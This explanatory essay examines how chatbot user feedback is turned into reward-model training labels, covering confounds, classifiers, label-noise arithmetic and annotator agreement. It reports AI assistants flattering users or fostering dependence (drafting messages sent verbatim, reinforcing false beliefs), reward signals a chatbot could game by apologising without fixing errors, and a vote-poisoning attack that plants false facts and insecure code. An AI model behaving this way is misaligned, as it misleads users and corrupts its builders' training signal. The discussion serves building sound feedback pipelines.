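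This correction can go too far. A longer answer to a reasoning problem may be better because it works through the steps, and the regression would then count some of that quality as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized trials. A builder could run a small one by having an editor pad half of a set of answers without adding information. If annotators then preferred the padded versions to the originals, better content could not be the reason.

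LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the analysis to emojis and tone. A language model sorted the chatbots' answers by tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of Arena votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. When the regression included tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

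Users did not always want cheerfulness. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests this is because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. A company that penalized every harsh answer in its data would mislabel the ones users had asked for. It could avoid this by comparing tones only among responses to similar requests. The analysis is observational, so the more cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

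Style seems to have had less influence in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which examined human preference pairs and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited effect. The chosen responses were slightly longer and slightly more positive on average, but they overlapped heavily with the rejected ones. Refusals did not strongly distinguish chosen from rejected responses either.

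A weak effect on single choices can matter once a company trains a language model on them. If longer answers win 55% of otherwise even comparisons, length is a poor guide to any one choice. But training may make answers longer more easily than it makes them more accurate, and longer answers can gain that small advantage on every prompt. A builder should therefore check whether answers get longer or more cheerful during training, even if style explains little of the original data.

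There is less published evidence on how style affects clicks. Someone who sees only one answer can't compare its length with another's, so the bias may be weaker. But users aren't told to ignore style, and Han and colleagues' warning about hearts and positive tone suggests that warmth affects reactions too.

### Ratings given before the consequences

Users often rate an answer before they know how it turns out. If a chatbot drafts a message to an estranged friend, the user may like the draft and press thumbs up, but regret sending it by the next day, in which case the label records only their first impression.

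This could be a serious problem in conversations with "disempowerment potential", which Sharma and colleagues studied. In these conversations, the user might come away with false beliefs, hand over a moral judgment to Claude or let Claude make a decision that depended on the user's own values. In one recurring pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word.

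The researchers used a language model to classify rated conversations by disempowerment potential. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across topics, so it was not simply a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

Ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments in ways that conflicted with their values. The markers for cases where users had acted often included expressions of regret. Plausibly, people give lower ratings when they recognize a mistake, and those with a new false belief usually don't.

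The data can't show that users preferred these responses to better ones, because users saw no alternatives. People who seek validation may also give thumbs up more readily, whatever the chatbot says. These conversations are also a minority, and severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. But high-risk conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where a company has few other ways to check whether an answer was good.

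Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour such responses. They had Claude write 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scored response made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it favoured disempowering ones less than raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

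A company could ask a sample of users to rate the same answer again a week later. If ratings fell for drafted messages but not for formulas, that would be a reason to give early clicks on drafted messages less weight. The second rating would still miss errors that users never discovered, so factual claims would need a separate check.

### Deliberate misuse

Some people give false labels on purpose. A user may praise offensive answers as a joke or tell a chatbot that a correct formula is wrong to see whether it changes its answer. If such users are few and their targets vary, they mostly add noise, but coordinated users who reward the same false claim add bias.

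*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under some conditions, a single user with no special access could use prompts and votes to change what a model later told everyone. The user could plant invented facts and false financial news, and make the model more likely to write insecure code. These votes look like ordinary feedback, so a filter for malformed or automated clicks may not catch them. The result also means that builders can't assume votes affect only style.

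An attack would probably be harder on a product with millions of ratings, where each person supplies a tiny share. Limiting labels per person would also help, but someone with many accounts could get around the limit. Builders can also check whether a cluster of votes supports a factual claim that no independent source confirms. Paid annotators can misbehave too, but the company knows who they are and can mix in comparisons with known answers to catch careless or dishonest work.

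### Checks for each confound

| Confound | Sources most affected | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood about something else | Messages, some clicks | Label the cause of the emotion separately from its polarity |
| Politeness and culture | Messages, star ratings | Compare languages on answers already known to be right or wrong |
| Sarcasm | Messages | See whether the user repeats the request after apparent praise |
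| Changed request | Messages, clicks | Have a reviewer judge the answer against the conversation up to that point |
| Complaint about an earlier answer | Messages, ratings of whole conversations | Have a reviewer mark which answer the user means |
| Vague prompt | Messages, clicks | Compare responses to the same prompt |
| Anger at a justified refusal | Messages, clicks | Review negative labels on refusals against the company's policy |
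| Praise for a jailbreak | Messages, clicks | Review positively labelled answers for harm |
| Agreement and flattery | All three | Pair a correction with an equally polite answer that agrees with a false belief |
| Length and formatting | Pairwise labels, perhaps clicks | Compare the same content at two lengths and in two formats |
| Warm or cheerful tone | Pairwise labels, clicks | Compare the same content in two tones |
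| Consequences not yet known | All three | Ask for a second rating later |
| Deliberate misuse | Clicks, messages, public votes | Retrain without suspicious accounts and compare the resulting scores |

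## Turning user messages into labels

Most of the checks for messages assume that someone has read each message and decided what it means. A popular chatbot receives too many messages for people to read them all, so companies have software label them and people review a sample. The software's mistakes then go into the reward model along with the users' biases.

### From a reply to a label

Suppose the chatbot has written its QUERY formula and the user has replied "that gives an error, I need it per month". The company starts by selecting every user message except the first in each conversation, because the first can't contain feedback. It then decides whether each selected message concerns the chatbot's previous response. "I'm so upset about my exam" doesn't, and neither does a question about something else, so both get the label "no feedback".

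The spreadsheet reply is about the formula, so it gets a negative polarity and a type, such as an error with a correction. Other replies are harder to label. "Brilliant, thanks" after a broken formula might be sarcasm, or it might come from someone who hasn't tried the formula yet. A classifier with no "unclear" option has to guess, and its guess looks the same in the data as a label based on good evidence. "Unclear" should also be separate from "no feedback", because this user did react to the formula. The company can leave unclear messages out of the training data or have someone read a sample of them.

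The label then has to go on the right response. Here the negative label belongs to the QUERY formula. If a bug shifted every label one turn later, the company would penalize the chatbot's repaired formula instead.

Labels are easier to check if the classifier quotes the words it treats as feedback. In their 2024 work on naturally occurring feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their classifier do this and threw away any label whose quoted words did not appear in a user's message. The quotation also lets a reviewer check a label without rereading the whole conversation.

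### Five types of feedback

The table applies Don-Yehiya and colleagues' five types, four of them negative, to the QUERY formula. The replies are invented.

| Type | What the user does | Possible reply to the QUERY formula |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "I want an Excel formula that adds up the sales column" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out a fault and explains it or says what to change | "That gives an error, I need it per month" |
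| Make aware without correction | Only points out that the response was wrong | "That's wrong" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the response should have included | "Which cell do I paste it into?" |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the response was good, or thanks the chatbot | "That works, thank you" |

A request for clarification is the mildest of the negative types, since it often means the response was on the right track. A repeated request is the easiest to miss, because it may contain no critical words. For example, "I want an Excel formula that adds up the sales column" looks like a new request when read without the earlier messages.

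Liu and colleagues found that 5 of 443 messages fit more than one type, and they gave each of those 5 a single label. When negative types overlapped, they prioritized corrections, then complaints without a correction, then requests for clarification, then rephrased requests. They assumed in their written rules that praise and criticism never overlap, but in one of their examples a user calls an answer good and asks the model to continue from step 17.

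A single label for the spreadsheet reply would also combine the error with the later request for months. A company could label them separately and train only on the label for the error.

Requests for clarification are hard to distinguish from new requests. In one conversation that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a user said they wanted to know how the model worked, got a general answer, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The automatic labeller labelled this a request for clarification. The researchers had counted it as a new request, though they could see the case for the other reading.

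### How closely people agree

If two careful readers often disagree about a message, nobody can say whether a classifier labelled it correctly. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 messages, each marks 60 of them as feedback, and they agree on 85. By chance they would both say "feedback" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "no feedback" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.69. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If each annotator marked only 5 messages as feedback, they would agree on about 90 by chance, and kappa would be close to zero even if they agreed on 91.

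Two researchers on Liu's team independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or none, and 0.60 when they also chose among the four negative types. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a second annotator repeat part of the annotation, and the kappa was 0.65 on whether there was feedback. When both annotators found feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

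These annotators knew the guidelines well, so new annotators might agree less. Polarity labels are also more reliable than type labels in these results, so anyone using the types can expect two people to sort a fair number of messages differently.

### Keyword lists

The cheapest method is to search messages for particular words. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and developers found a keyword list in it. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that keyword matching costs almost nothing, while using a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale.

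Kim describes the flag as a measure of product health that would show whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Futurism's *Rage Counter* quotes another developer who also found that a match doesn't change the assistant's behaviour and only adds a negative mark to Anthropic's analytics. Neither report contains evidence that Anthropic trains models on these marks. The company did not answer Scientific American's request for comment, so what happens to the marks after logging isn't public. In the same Scientific American article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for another.

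A list like this can be good enough for monitoring but not for training. If users swear about as readily as before, a rise in matching messages from 2% before a release to 3% after it probably means that something has got worse, even if the list misses most complaints. In training, each label goes on a particular response. "That gives an error, I need it per month" contains none of the reported phrases, so the broken formula would get no label, while the response that prompted "wtf, that actually worked" could get a negative one.

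### General sentiment classifiers

A general sentiment classifier recognizes more than a fixed list of words, but it measures the sentiment of a message, not the feedback in it. Pang and colleagues still tried using sentiment as a training signal.

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, compared such a classifier with small, simple ones that each detected one kind of feedback. They trained one small classifier for gratitude and another for negative feedback, using GPT-4's labels of Bing Copilot conversations. They scored every classifier by the probability that it would rank a random conversation with the relevant feedback above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

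| Classifier | Gratitude | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| General sentiment | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.975 | 0.916 |

The sentiment classifier did worst on complaints, which make up most of the feedback in messages. But the comparison favours the trained classifiers, because GPT-4 supplied both their training labels and the labels used to score them. The results still show that a classifier that is cheap to run can reproduce much of GPT-4's labelling, which is useful for a company with billions of conversations, but it would also reproduce GPT-4's mistakes.

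### Prompted language models

A company can also give a language model the conversation and a description of the feedback types, and ask it to find examples. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that this method detected frustration better than the ready-made tools they tested, with a 16% relative improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to find feedback in conversations where a person had already marked 101 pieces of it. Mixtral returned 134 pieces, of which 58 matched the person's. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was therefore 43% (58 of 134), and its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 57% (58 of 101). When the type of feedback also had to match, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%.

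The researchers then ran the method on about 334,000 conversations and collected 173,859 labels. If precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 of them would match what a person would have marked. Some of the others might still be useful, since cases like the question about running the model at home are debatable. In the test, the model never confused praise with negative feedback, so most of its errors were about whether a message was feedback at all.

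The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the five types from it and asked only for text that revealed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages. None matched the person's labels, and many were the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it comes before any response. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of the feedback it found. Adding worked examples to the prompt seemed to confuse Mixtral.

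Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini that included examples. They compared it with the earlier prompt on whole conversations in which they had labelled every message after the first.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues' | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The new prompt found more feedback but still missed almost two thirds of it. Its precision is also worse than it looks. According to Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the results, about 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have given 67% precision and 100% recall. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the messages contain feedback.

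The same prompt did better on shorter extracts containing only the request, the response and the user's reply, where it found 69% of the feedback. These examples were also easier, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already picked them out as feedback, so the shorter text may not explain all of the improvement. A builder can test this easily by labelling the same messages with and without the earlier conversation. Short extracts do lose some information, such as whether the user mentioned months much earlier in the conversation.

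Both models are old, and current ones would probably follow the definitions more closely, but they would still have to label messages that people interpret differently.

### Why rare praise is hard to label

In the first sample that Peng and colleagues classified, about 1% of follow-up messages were positive and 17% negative. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the messages of either kind and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 messages, it would produce these labels:

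| | Praise | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 1,700 |
| Real cases found | 90 | 1,530 |
| False alarms | 99 | 83 |
| Share of labels that are right | 48% | 95% |

More than half of the praise labels are wrong, although the classifier makes errors at the same rate for both kinds. The cause is the 9,900 messages that aren't praise, because even 1% of them outnumber the real praise it finds. In general:

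precision = (share of real cases × recall) ÷ (share of real cases × recall + share of other messages × false-positive rate)

For 90% of the praise labels to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from 99 to 10, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

Published results for detecting praise vary widely. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral to look only for praise and repeated requests, half of its praise labels were correct. With Liu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 25.8% precision and 32% recall on praise in full conversations. Liu and colleagues report that the older prompt found all of the praise with 70% precision, so a prompt that is better overall can be worse for one type of feedback. None of these percentages is very reliable, because the data contained little praise.

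One remedy is to check every praise label a second time. In the example, this means reading only 189 of the 10,000 messages. A person could check a sample and a stronger model could check the rest. The second model will miss some false alarms if the same wording misleads both models. For example, "Can you add March? Thanks in advance" might mislead both because it contains thanks, but it is a request. The company should also read some messages that the classifier did not flag, since reviewing the flagged ones can't show how much praise it missed.

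### Learned rubrics

People who write a prompt have to guess how users express satisfaction. Lin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, developed a method called SPUR that derives the instructions from conversations users have already rated with a thumb. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
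2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, a batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. GPT-4 checks a new conversation for all twenty signs and gives each one it finds a score from 1 to 10, according to how much it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction.

The overall score is the total for signs of satisfaction minus the total for signs of dissatisfaction. Reviewers can see which signs produced the score, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model's single number.

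Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Bing Copilot conversations, using about 400 for training and checking its predictions against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They reported weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives more weight to common classes.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 |
| Linear model on numerical summaries of the text | 73.3 |
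| GPT-4 with a plain instruction | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 with two examples | 61.9 |
| An existing open reward model | 52.7 |

SPUR beat the plain instruction by 7 points, though Microsoft's own summary of the research gives a smaller gap, 77.4 against 74.1. A linear model that needs much less compute came within about 2 points of SPUR. SPUR's lead over the linear model was much larger on three sets of conversations about bookings and recommendations. On those sets, signs learned from the same kind of conversation also worked 9 to 21% better than signs learned from Copilot conversations, so a company should derive its own.

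SPUR estimates a user's satisfaction with a whole conversation, which can conflict with a label for one response. Its signs of satisfaction for Copilot include follow-up questions and polite corrections of the chatbot's mistakes. If the spreadsheet user wrote "sorry, that gives an error, could you do it per month?", GPT-4 might add 5 points for the polite correction and 4 for the follow-up, and subtract 7 for the error (these scores are invented). The total would be +2, even though the formula is broken. The same message would be negative under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' feedback types.

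Some signs, as worded, would also cause problems in training. The sign for errors applies when the user points out a mistake and the chatbot neither acknowledges it nor apologizes, so a chatbot could avoid the penalty by apologizing without fixing the formula. Another sign counts the absence of negative emotion as satisfaction, which would credit the chatbot when a disappointed user leaves quietly. Lin and colleagues designed SPUR to understand and evaluate conversations, and a builder would have to rewrite signs like these before using it for rewards.

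### Checking labels against people and thumbs

OpenAI has compared its own message labels with human judgments and clicks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier called Interaction Quality, which labels an interaction Good, Bad or Unknown based on signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. The ratio of Good to Bad labels was about three to one for interactions in late 2024 and more than four to one by July 2025. The classifier runs on GPT-5, and OpenAI has not published its prompt.

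The researchers had three annotators label 149 WildChat messages in the same way. The average kappa between two annotators was only 0.20. The classifier agreed with the annotators' most common answer at 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.27. On whether a message was related to work, the annotators agreed at 0.66, and a classifier agreed with their most common answer at 0.83. The low figures for satisfaction therefore don't seem to come from careless annotators.

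The task made agreement difficult. OpenAI's annotators saw the user's message, a one-sentence summary of the conversation before it and the user's next message, but not ChatGPT's response. They couldn't tell from "I need it per month" whether ChatGPT had ignored a condition or the user had just added one. They also had to infer how satisfied the user was, while Liu and colleagues' annotators read the whole conversation and identified what the user was doing, such as correcting an error. Both differences probably help explain why agreement was 0.70 for Liu and colleagues and 0.20 for OpenAI. A company will get more consistent labels if it shows annotators the response and asks what feedback the user gave on it.

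Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier, arguing that the low agreement mainly reflects how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. Even if that is right, it doesn't make the individual labels more accurate. They also compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings after which the user sent another message. Of these, 86% were thumbs up. After a thumbs up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled Good as Bad, but after a thumbs down the two labels were about equally likely. Roughly half of the Unknown labels followed a thumbs up, and the rest followed a thumbs down.

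These ratios show roughly how far to trust each label. Take 1,000 rated answers and assume, since the number of Unknown labels has to be invented here, that 40 fall on each side:

| | Good | Bad | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 thumbs up | 742 | 78 | 40 |
| 140 thumbs down | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Only 50 of the 128 Bad labels, or 39%, would follow a thumbs down. With fewer Unknown labels the share would rise, but not above about 46%. Even 39% is far more than the 14% of all ratings that were thumbs down, so the Bad label is informative. It could help a company find conversations worth reading, but a reward model that treated every Bad label as a dislike would often contradict the user's rating.

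Some of these contradictions may come from misleading clicks. A user might press thumbs up because the QUERY formula looks right, then paste it into Excel and write "that gives an error". A classifier that labelled this message Bad would be correct despite disagreeing with the thumb. Agreement with thumbs can also be misleadingly high. If users click thumbs up and write thanks after flattery, the two signals will match whether or not the answer was good. The comparison also covers only people who both clicked and wrote again, so it doesn't measure how accurately the classifier labels other users' messages. SPUR has this last problem too, since Lin and colleagues used thumbs both to derive its signs for Copilot and to test them.

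Information beyond the words of a conversation may help. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, collected about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated out of five, then tried to predict which of two conversations the same person had rated higher. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70.0% of the time. A model that used only timing and measures of how much the conversation repeated itself or drifted was right 68.2% of the time, and combining the two approaches raised this to 80.2%. Participants rated whole conversations on different topics, so the method can suggest that something went wrong but not which response was at fault.

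When a response is a formula or code, a company can check some labels by running it. For example, it can take a few hundred user replies to formulas, run each formula in the user's program, and count how often the classifier's negative labels follow a formula that failed. Reviewers would have to exclude complaints about other things, such as a missing month. Relationship advice and fiction can't be tested this way, so the company would have to rely on annotators who can see the response and the user's reply.

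## Calculating what label noise costs

Suppose a company finds that 30% of its message labels and 10% of its clicks are wrong, but it has 18 times as many message labels as clicks. If the errors are random, the company can use a short calculation to find which source is more valuable, though the answer can change if the errors are biased in one direction.

### Random errors

A positive label counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, so the average label for a kind of answer ranges from −1, when everyone dislikes it, to +1, when everyone likes it. If 75% of users like it, the average is +0.5.

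Now let chance flip a fraction e of the labels. A label that should be +1 stays +1 with probability 1 − e and becomes −1 with probability e, so its average value is:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

A label that should be −1 averages −(1 − 2e) for the same reason, so the average is multiplied by 1 − 2e. A true average of +0.5 appears as +0.4 if e is 0.1 and as +0.2 if e is 0.3. At e = 0.5 the labels are random, and the average is about zero whatever people thought.

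A company that knows e can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 1 − 2e, but this also magnifies the sampling error. When positive and negative labels are about equally common, the average of n labels has a variance of about 1/n. Dividing the average by 1 − 2e raises the variance to 1 ÷ (n(1 − 2e)²), which is what a smaller number of clean labels would give:

n_eff = n(1 − 2e)²

The figures in this example are invented, and for simplicity every turn has a follow-up message.

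| | Clicks | Message labels |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of turns with a label | 1% | 18% |
| Labels (n) | 10,000 | 180,000 |
| Share flipped (e) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Worth of one label, (1 − 2e)² | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Clean-label equivalent (n_eff) | 6,400 | 28,800 |

One click is worth four message labels, but there are enough messages that their labels are together worth 4.5 times as much as the clicks. They would still be worth more than the clicks until about 41% of them were wrong.

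An e of 0.3 is plausible for messages. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, 57% of the labels from a 2023 model did not match a person's. If the mismatched labels carried no information about the answers, measured differences between answers would shrink to 43% of their true size, the same as with an e of about 0.29.

Reward models can stay accurate despite a lot of random noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that deliberately flipping labels left their accuracy unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, although the models became less confident. This fits the formula, in which flips shrink the score difference between two answers without changing its sign. The sign alone determines which answer a reward model picks.

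### Adding bias

Let b be the error that would remain in the corrected average after unlimited labels, perhaps because users reward a friendly tone. The expected squared error is then about:

b² + 1/n_eff

More labels reduce only the second term. If b is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points in the share of satisfied users, b² is 0.0025, which equals the second term when n_eff is 400. Unlimited labels with this bias therefore give no better an estimate of the average than 400 clean, unbiased ones.

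Suppose the messages in the example have a bias of 0.05 and the clicks have none. The squared error is then 0.00253 for messages and 0.00016 for clicks, so the clicks are far better. Collecting ten times as many messages would only reduce their error to 0.00250. Even a bias of about 0.011 would cancel the advantage the messages had without bias. Real clicks are biased too, so at these volumes, which source has the smaller bias matters more than which has more labels.

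As with selection bias, the b that matters for a ranking is how much a source favours one kind of answer over another.

A reward model also has to learn about many kinds of request, each with only part of the data. With 100 equally common topics, each topic gets the equivalent of 288 clean message labels or 64 clean clicks. The squared error within a topic is then about 0.006 for messages and 0.016 for clicks, so messages are again more accurate despite their bias. In this example, they become more accurate than clicks at about 20 topics. The true number of separate topics is hard to determine, because a reward model applies some of what it learns about one topic to others. But plentiful, biased labels should be most useful for rare requests and least useful for traits such as tone. Every answer has a tone, so even the scarcer source has plenty of labels for it.

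### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose detailed answers have a true average of +0.2 on spreadsheet questions and −0.4 on health questions, with equally many labels for each. The overall average is −0.1. If the spreadsheet labels are accurate but random errors flip 40% of the health labels, the observed averages are +0.2 and −0.08, and the overall average is +0.06, so detailed answers appear popular. Dividing by 1 − 2e with the average error rate of 20% moves the estimate further from the true average, to +0.10.

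Errors also cluster on pairs close in quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that traditional methods for handling noise were poorly suited to preference data because they treat all examples alike. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences significantly harmed the reward model.

Flips can be more common in one direction, so *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a separate rate for each direction. If a classifier turns 10% of positive labels negative but 20% of negative labels positive, the average label for an evenly divided group of users is biased from zero to +0.10.

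Several labels from one user carry less information than the same number from different users. If each user gives k labels, and r is the correlation between two labels from the same user, the company should divide n_eff by 1 + (k − 1)r. If 9,000 users supplied the 180,000 message labels, 20 each, and r is 0.1, the clean-label equivalent falls from 28,800 to about 9,900.

Paid annotation has the same problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but these were so closely related that a reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples.

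Noise makes labels less useful when most of them fall on one side. If 80% of users are satisfied and e is 0.3, the 180,000 message labels are equivalent to about 19,600 clean ones instead of 28,800.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of e. If two people each make random errors at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives:

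(1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1

The left side is how much one label is worth, measured in clean labels. If annotators agree 75% of the time and all their disagreement is random error, each label is worth half a clean label.

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. More time and expertise don't necessarily raise agreement. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, took over an hour on average for each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. Agreement was close to 80% on the 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), but only 56% when people judged which argument was more persuasive in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026).

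People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own choices after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. They could answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the changed answers may not have been full reversals.

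| Source | Agreement | Implied e | Worth of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 72.6% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| *TaP* | About 80% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person twice | 68.0% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

An older result gives some support to this way of estimating e. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers at the same rate. If the errors were independent, the majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, and the actual figure was 77%.

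Agreement figures are comparable only if the studies handle ties and discarded data in the same way. Two people who compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same answer 44% of the time but named opposite winners only 10% of the time, because most of their disagreements involved a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but they calculated it after removing outlying annotations and pairs with large disagreements. A company that buys labels should ask for the agreement figure calculated before any filtering.

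### Ratings against pairwise choices

Pairwise choices are not always more reliable than ratings of single responses. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested both on German-to-English machine translations. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs. Both groups judged some items twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

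| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.28 | No adjustment available |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Same rater, repeated item | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The adjustment corrects for raters who generally give high or low scores, or who use more of the scale than others. The 0.51 for the best raters includes this adjustment. People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they compared pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reward models trained on the ratings tracked translation quality better than those trained on pairwise choices. They also improved the translation system more, by 1.1 points compared with 0.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

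The result may depend on the task. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5.

A company can correct for such habits only if each person rates many answers, and most users click too rarely for that. So the students' results are a poor guide to star or thumb ratings from the public. Kreutzer and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to improve translations of product titles with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site. The attempt failed, and they suspect the ratings were too unreliable.

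### Choices that the text doesn't predict

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recruited 59 online workers to ask chatbots about topics they probably knew a little about. In one part of the study, the workers saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. Reward models that saw only the text correctly predicted about 55% of the 695 choices, and larger models did no better.

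With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%.

Mistaken choices are only one possible reason for the 55% accuracy. There were also few examples to train on, the answers rarely contained errors that a newcomer would notice, and people may have wanted different things. Accuracy alone can't separate these causes. Mouse data may help predict careless choices. People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into, and someone who reads only one answer will probably choose it even if the other is better.

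Still, the mouse data seem to have carried some information about quality. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the choices that a reward model predicted from mouse and text features. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average gain was 0.35 points. Training on the workers' own choices gained only 0.11 points, but the training method was slightly different, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

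### Differences in taste

All these estimates of e treat disagreement as error, but two annotators can disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and every label is accurate. The true average is +0.2 in favour of short answers. If the company treats the 40% as errors, it will divide 0.2 by 1 − 0.8 and get +1, as if everyone preferred short answers.

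Taste explains much of the disagreement in some datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two sets of human preference data in which annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length contributed to 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, while factual errors and broken output contributed to only 14% and 24%. Reward models trained on majority votes separated the two responses in contested pairs about as clearly as in pairs where annotators agreed.

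If annotators' tastes differ from users', the result is bias. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts with crowdworkers on one of the same datasets. On pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Many of these differences cancelled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. But switching from experts to crowdworkers changed individual models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points. That is 0.056 on the scale from −1 to +1, so b = 0.05 is realistic. Which group is biased depends on whose preferences the company wants to serve.

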